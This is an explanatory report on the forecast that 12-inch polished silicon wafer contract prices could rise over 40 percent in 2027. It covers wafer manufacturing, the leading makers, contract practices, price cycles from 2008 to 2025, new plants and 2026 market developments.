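# The forecast that 12-inch silicon wafer prices could rise over 40 percent in 2027

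## What a 12-inch silicon wafer is and how it is sold

In late September 2026 the Commercial Times, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that prices in new supply contracts for 12-inch polished silicon wafers could rise by 40 percent or more in 2027. *部分涨幅或超50%！半导体12英寸硅片长约“涨声”起* (2026), the Chinese financial portal Eastmoney's (东方财富网) summary of the report, linked the possible rise to chipmakers expanding output of AI processors and memory at the same time.

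A silicon wafer is a thin disc of very pure crystalline silicon. Chipmakers build most chips on these discs, many on each disc, and then cut the chips apart. The 12-inch wafer measures 300 mm across and is the largest size in volume use. In this market, "wafer" means the blank disc, before a chipmaker has processed it.

### From polysilicon to finished wafer

Manufacture starts with polysilicon, highly purified silicon made up of many small crystals. Refiners convert crude silicon into trichlorosilane, a liquid they can distil, and react its vapour with hydrogen. *Silicon Wafer Production*, a technical guide from the American equipment supplier MKS, gives the main reaction as SiHCl3 + H2 → Si + 3HCl. Solid silicon settles out, and the plant reuses the by-products in the process. According to WACKER, a German chemical company, purity matters because foreign atoms change a chip's electrical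 properties. In its *Annual Report 2025*, WACKER ranks itself first in the world in polysilicon for the chip industry.

The wafer maker melts the polysilicon, touches a small seed crystal to the surface of the melt, then slowly pulls the seed up while rotating it, as shown in *会社案内パンフレット*, a brochure from the Japanese maker SUMCO. Liquid silicon freezes onto the seed and continues its arrangement of atoms, forming a single large crystal. This is the Czochralski method, and it yields a solid cylinder, or ingot, slightly wider than the wafers made from it. Small additions of other elements set how well the silicon conducts. *Polished wafers*, a product page from the German maker Siltronic, lists boron, phosphorus, arsenic and antimony, chosen to suit the customer's needs.

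Wire saws cut the ingot into discs less than a millimetre thick. The wire leaves grooves, so the maker grinds both faces. MicroChemicals' *Production of Silicon Wafers* describes machines that hold several wafers at once between counter-rotating pads, with an abrasive such as aluminium oxide or silicon carbide. Lapping, a finer kind of grinding, removes the remaining excess and typically brings the surface to within 2.5 micrometres of flat, according to MKS's *Single Crystal Silicon Wafer Manufacturing*. An acid bath then removes the outer layer of crystal, which sawing and grinding have damaged.

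Polishing gives the wafer its mirror surface. Makers usually polish smaller wafers on one side, but Siltronic polishes both sides of its 300 mm wafers at once, between an upper and a lower plate. The polishing fluid and pressure determine how flat the wafer is. After a final cleaning, the maker can sell it as a polished wafer.

To make an epitaxial wafer, the manufacturer heats a polished wafer with infrared lamps and passes a gas over it. Silicon from the gas settles on the surface and extends the crystal underneath, forming a thin layer almost free of defects. Because every epitaxial wafer starts as a polished one, both products depend on the same crystal pullers, saws and polishing lines.

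Polished and epitaxial wafers tend to go to different customers. Siltronic's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) assigns polished wafers to memory chips and epitaxial wafers to highly integrated microprocessors. The Chinese maker 沪硅产业 (National Silicon Industry Group, or NSIG) sells 12-inch polished wafers mainly for memory and epitaxial wafers mainly for logic chips (which include processors) and power devices, according to *关于2025年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函的回复公告* (2026), its reply to questions from the Shanghai stock exchange. A price forecast for polished wafers therefore concerns memory makers first. 观研报告网, a Chinese seller of market research, estimates that memory accounted for 52 percent of 12-inch wafers in 2023 and logic for 46 percent.

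### Blank discs and processed wafers

A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs. It buys blank wafers and sells processed ones, which carry finished chips and cost many times as much. Trade news uses "wafer prices" for both, but a foundry raising its prices is a separate event from a wafer maker raising the price of blank wafers, which are only one of the foundry's costs.

Coverage of the September forecast shows how easily the two are confused. TweakTown's *12-inch polished Silicon Wafer Prices could rise over 40% in 2027* (2026) named the right product. The headline of 新浪网's *AI吃光晶圆产能！2027年涨价40%+、2028年还要涨* (2026), on the Chinese portal Sina, begins roughly "AI eats up wafer capacity", and in Chinese trade usage "wafer capacity" normally means the capacity of chip plants. Capacity statistics can cause the same confusion. NSIG cites a projection by the industry association SEMI that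 the world's chip plants will be able to process 11.1 million 12-inch wafers a month in 2028. This figure does not measure how many discs wafer makers can supply.

### The makers

Five companies dominate the trade: Shin-Etsu and SUMCO of Japan, GlobalWafers of Taiwan, SK Siltron of South Korea, and Siltronic. In its report on 2025, Siltronic estimated that together they meet roughly 75 percent of world demand. MarketPublishers' *Global Silicon Wafer Market 2026 by Manufacturers, Regions, Type and Application*, a sales listing for a research report, gives the top five about 82 percent of revenue in 2023. The difference does not show that their share fell, because the first figure is a share of demand and the second a share of revenue, and they come from different counts. Both cover wafers of every diameter.

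西安奕斯伟材料's *上市公告书* (2025), the listing document of the Chinese wafer maker Xi'an ESWIN, gives 2024 revenues of 396.6 billion yen for SUMCO (about $2.6 billion at that year's exchange rates), 62.6 billion Taiwan dollars for GlobalWafers (about $1.9 billion) and 3.4 billion yuan for NSIG (under $500 million). Siltronic reported €1.41 billion, or about $1.5 billion. GlobalWafers' parent company owned 13.67 percent of Siltronic at the end of 2025, and Wacker Chemie, which supplies most of Siltronic's polysilicon, owned 30.83 percent.

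The main newcomers are Chinese: ESWIN, NSIG, Lion Microelectronics, TCL Zhonghuan and CCMC. 观研报告网 estimates that China's share of 12-inch wafer output rose from 1.18 percent in 2019 to 8.95 percent in 2023. The share must be much higher now. ESWIN makes and sells more than a million 12-inch wafers a month, according to TrendForce's *China’s 12-Inch Silicon Wafers Hit the Accelerator* (August 2026), and NSIG had capacity for 850,000 a month in 2025. Together that is almost a fifth of the 9.9 million a month that 观研报告网 expected the world's chip plants to be able to process in 2026. This is an upper estimate, because NSIG's figure is for capacity rather than sales and some of the wafers are test wafers, which chip plants use to check their equipment. Chinese wafers also do not replace the established makers' product one for one. NSIG itself describes a continuing shortage in China of domestically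 made 12-inch wafers, especially in the middle and upper grades.

### Spot orders and long-term agreements

Wafer makers sell most of their wafers directly to chip manufacturers and have few customers. Siltronic earns more than two-thirds of its sales from ten customers, and its three largest in 2025 were Intel, Samsung and TSMC, the biggest foundry. Two large companies therefore negotiate each price.

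A chipmaker that needs more wafers soon than its contracts provide buys them at the spot price, which responds quickly when supply tightens or loosens. Buyers can delay a purchase for as long as their stocks last, but NSIG says customers that held more than 90 days' supply in the boom years have since cut back to between 45 and 60 days.

Under a long-term agreement, a customer commits to buying wafers for several years. Siltronic says its agreements set minimum quantities, along with prices or price ranges. The customer gets a secure supply, and the maker gets the predictable income it needs because a new plant costs a great deal and takes years to fill. These contracts also keep contract prices from following the spot market for a time. In 2025, for example, Siltronic sold more wafer area than the year before, but its revenue fell 4.7 percent. It blamed price pressure outside its long-term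 agreements, as well as a weaker dollar, the closure of a line for small wafers and a less favourable product mix.

The spot price affects the contract price again when a contract expires. If the spot price has risen above the old contract price, the seller has a strong argument for charging more. 东方财富网 reported that analysts expected 12-inch spot prices to rise above contract prices in the fourth quarter of 2026, while some of the contracts that chipmakers had signed during the pandemic were coming up for renewal.

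When new contract prices rise, a maker's average selling price (its wafer revenue divided by the number of wafers sold) rises more slowly. Suppose all of a maker's wafers sell at the same price, and new agreements then raise that price by 40 percent for a quarter of its volume. If the price of the other three-quarters does not change, the average selling price rises by 10 percent.

Wafer makers disagree about how much of the trade runs on firm contracts. In its reply to the exchange, NSIG wrote that monthly or quarterly orders are normal throughout the industry, that binding orders usually reach only one to six months ahead, and that annual framework agreements set pricing rules and delivery priority but not volumes. This is hard to reconcile with Siltronic's minimum quantities. Siltronic's description is the better guide for 12-inch wafers, because NSIG was writing about two subsidiaries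 that make wafers of 200 mm and below, and was explaining to a regulator why they had no long-dated orders.

The use of long-term agreements also shifts with the market. In April 2025, SEMI analyst Sungho Yoon expected them to lose relevance as chipmakers moved to shorter and more customised purchasing (SEMI, *2025 Silicon Wafer Market*, 2025). Fifteen months later, the memory maker Micron and GlobalWafers announced a ten-year agreement, the longest in GlobalWafers' history, with $500 million in support from Micron (Chen, *Micron's 10-year deal with GlobalWafers signals tighter 12-inch supply*, DIGITIMES, 2026). But GlobalWafers' chair said in September 2026 that long-term agreements covered only a low share of the company's capacity because the new round of signing had just begun.

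Customers often provide this money as a prepayment, long before delivery. Prepayments helped fund the 12-inch plant that Siltronic opened in Singapore in 2024. Siltronic excludes them from its net cash flow because they change when cash arrives but do not add to the price. A prepayment lets the buyer reserve output from a plant that the maker might otherwise not build.

### Qualification

A chipmaker cannot switch to a cheaper wafer supplier until it has qualified the new wafers, which means running samples through its own production and checking that the chips come out as they should. For 12-inch wafers this takes one to two years, according to NSIG. The caution is reasonable because very small deviations in a supplier's product can cause a chipmaker considerable losses.

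Even an established supplier has to qualify its wafers with customers again when it opens a new plant. Siltronic's Singapore factory began operating at the start of 2024, and the company was still completing qualifications there with key customers in 2025. A chipmaker facing a large price increase for 2027 therefore has a realistic alternative only if it has already qualified a second supplier or started well beforehand. The delay also hurts wafer makers when demand is weak, because they cannot quickly fill idle machines with orders from new customers.

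### Why few prices are public

Silicon wafers for chips are made to each customer's specification, and buyers and sellers keep the terms private. Solar wafers, a much cheaper product used in solar panels, do have published prices, but the forecast does not cover them. On August 12, 2026, SMM's *Wafer Prices Officially Rise* (2026) listed three standard sizes of solar wafer at between 0.9 and 1.2 yuan each.

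When the Shanghai exchange asked NSIG for its prices by product, the company answered with an index in which 2024 equals 100 and withheld other parts of its reply as commercial secrets. The average price of its 12-inch polished wafers was 89.55 on that index in 2025, but the public reply does not give the price in yuan.

An average price can sometimes be calculated from a company's accounts. TrendForce reported that in the first half of 2026 Lion Microelectronics sold 515,500 epitaxial 12-inch wafers for 410 million yuan and about 608,800 polished ones for 203 million. That is about 795 yuan (a little over $100) per epitaxial wafer and 333 yuan (about $50) per polished one. The gap probably overstates the cost of the epitaxial layer. Such averages can mix wafers for saleable chips with cheaper test wafers, as NSIG's do, so they can change with the mix even if no customer pays a different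 price.

### Counting wafers by area

SEMI adds up wafers of all diameters by area, in millions of square inches (MSI). A 12-inch wafer is actually 300 mm, or 11.81 inches, in diameter, so its area is about 109.6 square inches and one million of them equal about 109.6 MSI. Using a diameter of exactly 12 inches would give 113.1 square inches, which is about 3 percent too high.

Wafer makers shipped 12,973 million square inches (MSI) of silicon in 2025, for revenue of $11.4 billion, SEMI (2026) reported in February. That area is equivalent to about 118 million 12-inch wafers. The average price was 88 cents per square inch, or roughly $96 for the area of one 12-inch wafer. This average covers all diameters and types, so actual 12-inch contract prices may not be close to it. The revenue total is also uncertain. TechInsights' *Silicon Wafer 300mm Drives Long-Term Growth* (2026) puts it at $13.4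 billion for the same year, which would raise the average to about $113 if SEMI's area is used. SEMI shows revenue falling 1.2 percent in 2025, while TechInsights shows it rising 0.7 percent.

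## 2017 to 2025: earlier price cycles and the plants they left behind

Dividing revenue by area for earlier years also gives a long public record of average wafer prices. SEMI's *2019 Global Silicon Shipments Dip From 2018 Record High* (2020) provides the revenue and area totals up to 2019, its *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments and Revenue Start Recovery in Late 2024* (2025) provides those for 2020 to 2024, and its February 2026 release provides those for 2025.

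| Year | Area shipped (MSI) | Revenue ($ billion) | Average price ($ per square inch) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 8,137 | 11.4 | 1.40 |
| 2016 | 10,738 | 7.2 | 0.67 |
| 2017 | 11,810 | 8.7 | 0.74 |
| 2018 | 12,732 | 11.4 | 0.89 |
| 2019 | 11,810 | 11.2 | 0.94 |
| 2020 | 12,407 | 11.2 | 0.90 |
| 2021 | 14,165 | 12.6 | 0.89 |
| 2022 | 14,713 | 13.8 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | 12,602 | 12.3 | 0.98 |
| 2024 | 12,266 | 11.5 | 0.94 |
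| 2025 | 12,973 | 11.4 | 0.88 |

The average wafer price has risen steeply only once since 2008. It climbed by a third between 2016 and 2018, far more than during the pandemic chip shortage.

### The shortage of 2017 and 2018

Wafer makers entered 2017 after years of low prices. Orders fell in the 2008 financial crisis, and by 2016 the average price was less than half its 2008 level. In March 2008, SUMCO announced plans to reach a capacity of 1.66 million 12-inch wafers a month, but it froze the expansion after the crisis. The next increase on the timeline in its results presentation, *2018年12月期 第3四半期 決算説明会* (2018), dates from August 2017. Suppliers said that prices were too low to allow investment in 12-inch capacity, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Silicon Wafers*. When demand picked up, they had little spare capacity.

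Doris Hsu, who chairs GlobalWafers, expected supply to fall 3 percent short of demand in 2017, according to Fudzilla's *Silicon wafer prices will rise this year due to demand increase*. Even a shortage that small can raise prices a lot, because chipmakers have no substitute for wafers and lose more by leaving a plant idle than by paying extra. Memory makers could also afford higher wafer prices because the contract price of DRAM for personal computers, which serves as their working memory, had risen by almost 170 percent between June 2016 and October 2017, ETNews (2017) reported.

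Siltronic said its dollar prices for 12-inch wafers were about 30 percent higher in the fourth quarter of 2017 than a year earlier. SUMCO's *2017年12月期 決算説明会* (2018) reports a rise of just over 20 percent for the same period and a plan to raise prices by about 20 percent more in 2018. In November 2018 the company put its 12-inch price for that quarter at 45 percent above its late-2016 level. It called the increase 値戻し, or a return to earlier prices. SUMCO's prices may have risen more slowly than Siltronic's because it reset long-term contract prices at fixed intervals, some quarterly and others only once a year.

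The 2017 to 2018 price rise is the nearest precedent for the 2027 forecast, though it took two years instead of one. The 2017 and 2018 figures appear to cover all the 12-inch wafers each company sold, including those delivered under older contracts, while the September 2026 forecast covers only new contracts. A 40 percent rise in new contract prices could therefore raise a maker's average price by less than Siltronic's rose in 2017.

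Market observers overestimated how fast wafer prices would rise in 2017. They generally predicted a 30 percent increase in the second half of the year alone, while GlobalWafers expected 10 percent, according to the trade site Semiconductor For You. Siltronic's prices did rise 30 percent, but over a full year.

Nearly all of the extra revenue became profit. Excluding one-time expenses, Siltronic's production cost per unit of wafer area fell in 2017 because its plants were fuller. Its operating profit rose from €27 million in 2016 to €236 million in 2017 and €498 million in 2018 (Siltronic, 2019). SUMCO's operating profit rose from 14 billion yen in 2016 to an expected 85 billion in 2018. Across the industry, revenue grew 31 percent in 2018 while wafer area grew 8 percent, according to SEMI's *Annual Silicon Shipments Hit Record High, Market Exceeds $10 Billion* (2019).

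The makers added little capacity in response. SUMCO planned to add 110,000 12-inch wafers a month and Siltronic 70,000, together about 3 percent of world demand, which was then about 5.6 million a month. ETNews attributed the restraint to the makers' fear that extra supply would push prices down again, as it had after 2012 for the South Korean maker now called SK Siltron.

### Falling demand and rising prices in 2019

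The shortage ended as demand from memory makers weakened. By November 2018 they were postponing expansions, and SUMCO noted that their sudden requests for extra wafers had died down. Wafer shipments fell 7 percent in 2019, which SEMI attributed to a soft memory market and customers using up their stocks.

Revenue fell by only 2 percent that year because the average price kept rising. SUMCO's *FY2018 Results* (2019) explains how prices could rise during what the company described as a correction in world demand for 12-inch wafers. SUMCO planned to produce the volumes in its long-term contracts and to keep raising prices as those contracts provided. It had also nearly finished signing contracts for 2021 onward at the higher prices. The average price fell by about 6 percent over 2020 and 2021 but was still a third above its 2016 low.

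Forecasts made at the top of the cycle proved too optimistic. TECHCET, a chip-materials advisory firm, had thought the shortage could last through 2021. SUMCO added up what its customers said they would need, leaving out some Chinese ones, and got growth of 9.7 percent a year to 2022. Nine months later it repeated the calculation and got 6.5 percent. SUMCO's own estimate, based on world economic growth, was 4 percent. Actual shipments grew by 3.7 percent a year between 2018 and 2022, but the comparison is loose because that figure covers all wafer sizes and SUMCO's covered only 12-inch wafers. Still, customers who fear a shortage have a reason to overstate their needs, and wafer makers plan their plants partly on what customers tell them.

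### The contracts of 2021 and 2022

Wafer shipments rose 14 percent in 2021 as chipmakers tried to ease a worldwide chip shortage. That September, SUMCO's chief executive, Mayuki Hashimoto, said, "We are sold out until 2026," according to Reuters' *Japan's SUMCO to raise $1.1 billion from new shares*. In SVMI's *Japanese silicon wafer maker Sumco plans $2bn expansion*, he described the agreements behind those sales as five-year contracts with fixed prices and quantities.

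Unlike in 2017, when they raised prices and built little, the makers this time built a great deal of new capacity, and the average price rose only 5 percent in 2022 and 4 percent in 2023. The contracts explain much of the difference. A customer that agreed to take wafers for five years gave the maker enough certainty to borrow and build, and in return it locked in a price. SUMCO paid for its expansion partly by selling 128 billion yen of new shares. Siltronic spent €2.4 billion on plant and equipment in 2022 and 2023, when its sales totaled €3.3 billion. It used its own cash, customer prepayments and several loans, including one from the European Investment Bank.

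### The glut of 2023 and 2024

Demand fell before any of the new plants had opened. Overall shipments dropped 14.3 percent in 2023. SEMI's *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments and Revenue Fall in 2023* (2024) reports that 12-inch polished wafer shipments fell 13 percent and 12-inch epitaxial wafer shipments fell 5 percent. The 2027 forecast is for polished wafers, which go mainly to memory makers and so lose the most demand in a memory slump.

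Memory makers' stocks of raw materials, measured relative to sales, reached five times the historical average after the pandemic, SEMI analyst Sungho Yoon wrote in April 2025. Minimum quantities in long-term agreements probably contributed, since they oblige customers to keep taking wafers they don't need yet. The stocks shrank in 2023 and 2024 but remained above their pre-pandemic level.

Prices again lagged shipments. The average price in 2023, when shipments fell most, was the highest since 2011. It fell 4 percent in 2024, when shipments fell another 2.7 percent, and fell further in 2025 even though shipments were growing again. Siltronic's sales fell from €1.81 billion in 2022 to €1.35 billion in 2025.

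### The new plants

Siltronic decided in July 2021 to build a second 12-inch plant in Singapore. According to Evertiq, an electronics news site, the company made the plant's first test wafers slightly ahead of schedule and expected to have spent around €2 billion by the end of 2024. When the plant opened that year, Siltronic said reaching full capacity would take several years. It has since slowed the ramp-up because demand stayed below its original expectations.

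The plant costs Siltronic money whether or not it runs at full capacity. In August 2025 the company began to depreciate most of the plant, which means charging a share of the construction cost against profit each year. This added €95 million to its costs in 2025 and helped turn an operating profit of €125 million into a loss of €26 million.

GlobalWafers announced expansions worth 100 billion Taiwan dollars (about $3.6 billion) in February 2022. The largest project is in Sherman, Texas, where it planned to make up to 1.2 million 12-inch wafers a month after several stages of construction, according to a company announcement published by the US Department of Commerce. Manufacturing Dive reported that the initial investment was $3.5 billion. The US government has awarded up to $406 million towards this plant and a smaller one in Missouri, according to NIST's *GlobalWafers (Missouri)*. The Missouri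 plant makes silicon-on-insulator wafers, a speciality product with a buried insulating layer, so it does not add to the supply of ordinary polished wafers.

GlobalWafers chose Sherman for its Texas plant in May 2022, broke ground that December and opened the plant in May 2025, according to Evertiq's *GlobalWafers opens Texas wafer plant, announces major expansion* (2025). SemiMedia (2023) reported that in October 2023 the company still expected the first wafers by the end of 2024. At the opening, GlobalWafers pledged another $4 billion for the third and fourth of six possible phases. Eight months later, Hsu said in an interview published in Chen and Chen's *GlobalWafers' Texas plant holds six-phase expansion potential* (2026) that Sherman had begun shipping small volumes, and that the company had started designing the second phase but had not awarded construction contracts. Hsu's conditions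 for expanding further were real customer demand, reasonable prices and a long-term commitment from both sides.

If the six phases are the same size, the first can make about 200,000 wafers a month, so the 1.2 million a month in the original announcement is a poor guide to supply this decade. Hiring plans are a rough indication of the pace of expansion. GlobalWafers had 180 permanent employees at Sherman when the plant opened and plans to have 650 by the end of 2028.

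The company's other new 12-inch plant is at Novara in Italy. It cost €450 million, of which €103 million was public money, and opened in October 2025, according to Evertiq's *GlobalWafers opens new 300mm wafer plant in Italy* (2025). GlobalWafers first aimed for 2023, but the timetable depended on the release of the subsidy, as Evertiq's *GlobalWafers wins EU support for 12-inch chip plant in Italy* explains. fDi Intelligence gives the plant's capacity as one million wafers a year, or about 83,000 a month, with room to double. Some of this output will replace wafers the company now imports from Asia.

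The Novara investment, a rough guide to the cost of new capacity, comes to about €5,400 for each wafer of monthly capacity, compared with about €2,000 for Siltronic's 2017 expansion, which added machines at existing sites. Inflation accounts for part of the difference, and the Italian budget may include work on other products. But a maker that has to put up a new building needs a higher wafer price or a larger prepayment to justify the project.

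During the pandemic, SUMCO planned a 201.5 billion yen (about $1.8 billion) plant in Saga Prefecture that would start up in stages from the second half of 2023 and run fully from 2025. More than half of the money was for wafer-making equipment, based on the breakdown in eeNews Europe's *2bn boost 300mm silicon wafer supply*. SUMCO would not disclose the plant's capacity, citing customer contracts. It was still increasing production at a new factory in early 2026, according to Japan IR's results summary, *Sumco Corporation*.

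In 2023 SUMCO announced two more plants in the same prefecture, at Imari and Yoshinogari, for 225 billion yen. In March 2026 it postponed both and chose to upgrade machines at its existing sites instead, so the Japanese government cut its maximum subsidy from 75 billion yen to 19.3 billion, according to TrendForce's *SUMCO Delays Construction of Two Silicon Wafer Fabs Amid Market Shift* (2026). The upgrades are meant to produce the flatter, cleaner wafers that makers of the most advanced chips demand. Evertiq's *SUMCO shifts strategy from new fab to equipment upgrades* (2026) reports that SUMCO considered the upgrades more economical than new buildings and will decide on Yoshinogari once the market is clearer. SUMCO was describing AI demand as growing rapidly when it made this choice, six months before the forecast of a 40 percent price rise.

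Chinese makers have added more capacity than any one of these projects. NSIG's 850,000 wafers a month and ESWIN's million or more are each several times the likely output of the first phase at Sherman. In April 2025 Yoon said Chinese suppliers were already well established in 200 mm wafers at home and were now putting more of their investment into 12-inch wafers. They were competing hard on price, so the five large makers faced Chinese rivals inside China and one another elsewhere. Semiconductor Digest, summarising a TECHCET report, described China's government-backed expansion as a growing source of price pressure worldwide.

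### Prices in 2025

The five large makers therefore all had new sites ready to increase production while prices were weak. According to Yoon, depreciation on those sites gave them a strong incentive to keep machines running even at poor prices.

The 2025 totals fit this account. Area rose 5.8 percent while revenue fell 1.2 percent, so the average price fell about 6.6 percent in one year (0.988 ÷ 1.058 ≈ 0.934), to 88 cents per square inch.

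A shift in the types of wafer customers bought may have hidden part of the decline. SEMI attributes the growth in shipments to advanced epitaxial wafers and to polished wafers for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside AI processors. Both are probably more expensive than the average wafer. SEMI attributes weak revenue to older types of chips, whose demand and prices had not yet improved. The product in the forecast also seems to have done worse than the whole market, since NSIG's price index for 12-inch polished wafers fell by about 10 percent in 2025. But NSIG is only one company, and its product mix also affects the index.

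TechInsights' revenue total is probably higher than SEMI's because it uses a wider definition. The total is based on the 2025–2026 edition of the Critical Materials Report on silicon wafers. An earlier TECHCET forecast from the same series included silicon-on-insulator wafers, which are expensive and do not appear in SEMI's list of what it counts. That forecast also put 2025 shipments at 13,076 MSI, within 1 percent of the area SEMI later reported. Because the areas are so close, the extra $2 billion is more likely to come from more expensive products than from makers that SEMI leaves out. TECHCET had expected revenue to grow 6.7 percent in 2025, but it grew 0.7 percent according to TechInsights' figures.

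The average price fell by 10 percent between 2023 and 2025, so a rise of 11 percent in 2027 would only return it to its 2023 level. A rise of 40 percent across the whole market would take it to about $1.23, higher than in any year since 2008.

### What forecasters expected for 2027

Forecasts from 2024 and 2025 differed on whether demand would grow in 2027. SEMI's *Silicon Wafer Market Outlook* (2024), which Yoon also wrote, forecast a "notable slowdown" that year. In the base case of Yoon's April 2025 analysis, shipments would grow 5.1 percent in 2025 and 5.4 percent in 2026, fall 6.2 percent in 2027 and recover by 9.8 percent in 2028.

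The reasoning relied on the usual memory cycle. Wafer shipments had tended to slow some time after DRAM prices peaked, and to grow faster when memory makers' stocks were shrinking quickly relative to sales. In April 2025 Yoon thought DRAM prices were rising because producers had cut output, and that demand had contributed little. He did not expect a real upturn unless prices rose by more than 20 percent in each of the last two quarters of the year. New US tariffs added to the uncertainty. In its report on 2025, Siltronic said many memory customers were benefiting from high prices and were limited mainly by their own capacity. That weakens one of the main reasons to expect a fall in 2027, though Siltronic added that wafer makers had not yet felt the full benefit.

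Six months after Yoon's analysis, SEMI (2025) published its annual forecast, which draws on information from wafer makers. It projected steady growth from 12,824 MSI in 2025 to a record 15,485 MSI in 2028, averaging about 6.5 percent a year.

On this path, shipments in 2027 would be around 14,500 MSI, compared with around 12,750 in Yoon's base case. The gap is equivalent to about 1.4 million 12-inch wafers a month, so whether a shortage is expected depends largely on which forecast is used. The annual forecast also warrants some caution, because SEMI's *Global Silicon Wafer Shipments to Remain Soft in 2024* (2024) projected 10 percent growth for 2025 and actual growth was 5.8 percent.

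None of these forecasts gave a price for 2027. TechInsights came closest in May 2026, when it projected that revenue would grow by 3.6 percent a year to 2030 and shipments by 3 percent. Those rates imply that the average price would rise by only about 0.6 percent a year.

### How much more supply could reach the market in 2027

Each year of 6.5 percent growth on 2025 shipments would require the equivalent of about 640,000 more 12-inch wafers a month. At full capacity, the first phase at Sherman and the present line at Novara would together provide about 280,000 a month, less than half of that, and neither is likely to reach full capacity in 2027. Hsu said Sherman would ramp up slowly because it does everything from growing the crystal to finishing the wafer, which lengthens sampling and certification. GlobalWafers cannot make up the difference in Asia either, because its plants in Taiwan,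 South Korea and Japan were already running at record rates in January 2026.

Siltronic's Singapore plant could raise output faster. The building exists, key customers have qualified its wafers, and Siltronic has been limiting the plant's growth for lack of demand. SUMCO's Saga plant may also have room to produce more. Chinese makers could add the most supply, but in 2027 mainly for chipmakers that have already qualified their wafers. They can still ease a shortage indirectly, because each wafer a Chinese chipmaker buys at home leaves the established makers one more to sell to other customers.

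A plant approved in response to the 2026 price talk will come too late to add supply in 2027. Siltronic's Singapore plant started operating about two and a half years after the company decided to build it, and it took about four years from that decision to complete enough customer qualifications to begin depreciation. At that pace, a project approved in September 2026 would start up in early 2029 and complete qualification with its main customers in late 2030. Adding machines to an existing site is quicker, but still too slow. When Siltronic decided on its 70,000-wafer expansion in September 2017, it planned to finish in mid-2019. The same schedule, starting in September 2026, would end in mid-2028.

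## January to mid-September 2026: prices stop falling and contracts are reopened

Wafer prices stopped falling in early 2026, more than half a year after GlobalWafers began asking for increases. It opened talks with some customers in the second quarter of 2025, when spot prices had been falling for three to four quarters. By August 2025 it had reached no agreements, but it thought new prices might apply from the fourth quarter or early 2026, according to Chen and Kuo in *GlobalWafers reframes tariff uncertainties into advantages*.

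That timetable slipped, and the company's forecasts of when prices will rise have so far been too early. In March 2026 it described the first quarter as the low point for prices, as Chen reported in *GlobalWafers sees 1Q26 silicon wafer prices bottoming as global capacity boosts revenue*. In the spring it expected better prices in the second half of the year, especially for 12-inch wafers, according to *GlobalWafers (6488) Q1 2026 earnings summary*, a digest from the investor service Quartr. According to a later Quartr digest, the company expected a higher average selling price from 2027.

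The boom in chip prices did not help wafer makers at once. On an early 2026 earnings call transcribed by Stock Alarm, SUMCO's managers said their customers could charge more because those customers could not make enough chips, so SUMCO did not expect wafer volumes to jump. A chip plant that is already full cannot use more wafers, whatever its chips sell for. SUMCO expected customers to keep honouring contract prices, but spot prices for 200 mm wafers were still falling.

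### Fuller plants, flat prices

SEMI (2026) reported that wafer makers shipped 3,275 million square inches (MSI) in the first quarter of 2026 and 3,573 MSI in the second. The half-year total was 10 percent higher than in the weak first half of 2025, but only about 1.5 percent higher than in the second half. Even at the second-quarter pace, annual shipments would be about 14,300 MSI, 3 percent below the 2022 record.

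Demand for 12-inch wafers was stronger than these totals suggest. GlobalWafers used just over 90 percent of its 12-inch capacity in the second quarter of 2025. In May 2026 it said its 12-inch plants were running at full capacity, apart from new lines still increasing output. SUMCO shipped a record number of 12-inch wafers in the second quarter of 2026, according to Quartr's *Sumco (3436) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026).

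Plants were full, but prices had not yet risen. Quartr's *GlobalWafers (6488) Q2 2026 earnings summary* (2026) shows the company's revenue rising 8.8 percent from the first quarter to the second. Industry shipments rose 9.1 percent in the same period, so revenue per wafer was probably about flat. GlobalWafers' first-half revenue was 7.6 percent lower than a year earlier. The Taiwan dollar had moved little against the US dollar, so lower prices or a cheaper mix of products must explain most of the drop, unless the company sold fewer wafers.

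Siltronic also expected to earn less per wafer in 2026 as a whole. On July 30 it forecast that its revenue for the year would fall by a low-to-mid single-digit percentage even though it expected to sell significantly more wafer area, as Ergenay reported in *Siltronic raises sales outlook as 300 mm wafer demand stays strong*. Exchange rates may account for part of the gap.

### Rising costs

In early May GlobalWafers said it would discuss price increases with customers from the second half of the year. Hsu attributed this to higher costs for raw materials, energy and logistics, Taipei Times (2026) reported. At the shareholders' meeting on May 25 Hsu also cited the cost of petrochemical materials, and the company said it could no longer absorb all of these costs, according to SemiMedia's *GlobalWafers plans silicon wafer price increases as AI and automotive demand recover* (2026).

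The company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, fell from 31.6 percent in 2024 to 24.1 percent in 2025, according to Quartr's *GlobalWafers (6488) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026), and to 20.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Energy and materials costs caused only part of the decline. Focus Taiwan's *GlobalWafers 12-inch production sites fully utilized on rising demand* (2026) also lists the cost of starting up new capacity and the end of one-time gains, including an Italian subsidy that had raised the previous quarter's results.

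Depreciation on the new plants is probably the more lasting burden. GlobalWafers expected it to reach 12 billion Taiwan dollars (about $380 million) in 2026, about a fifth of its 2025 sales, and to keep rising for several years.

These margins roughly show how large a price increase the makers needed. GlobalWafers' production costs were 79.3 percent of revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 68.4 percent in 2024. If costs and volumes stayed the same, it would have to raise prices across all its products by about 16 percent to restore its 2024 margin (79.3 ÷ 68.4 ≈ 1.16). The gross margin of 沪硅产业 (NSIG) fell from minus 9 percent in 2024 to minus 17 percent in 2025, so it needed an increase of about 17 percent just to cover production costs. Costs can therefore justify a substantial increase, but 40 percent on all wafers would be well above what GlobalWafers needed to restore its 2024 margin.

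### The Micron agreement

On July 9, Micron (2026) announced plans to invest up to $3 billion in its American supply chain, including $500 million to GlobalWafers for the 12-inch plant in Sherman, Texas. Micron describes the $500 million as "strategic financing support", which could mean a loan, a prepayment or something else. The two companies also plan a ten-year supply agreement that will give Micron access to "significant raw silicon wafer capacity". The announcement gives no volume, price or start date for the agreement.

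In July, Micron said the deal still depended on definitive agreements and customary approvals, and GlobalWafers spoke of a "mutual intent", according to Focus Taiwan's *GlobalWafers, Micron reach consensus on long-term partnership deal* (2026). By mid-August, Quartr was listing the ten-year agreement as signed.

Micron has several reasons to pay in advance. In December 2025 it told investors that it could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand, and the first of its new Idaho plants should start producing in mid-2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron lifts U.S. spending to $250 billion*. The plant will need qualified wafers as soon as it opens, and qualification takes one to two years, so Micron must choose a supplier well before then.

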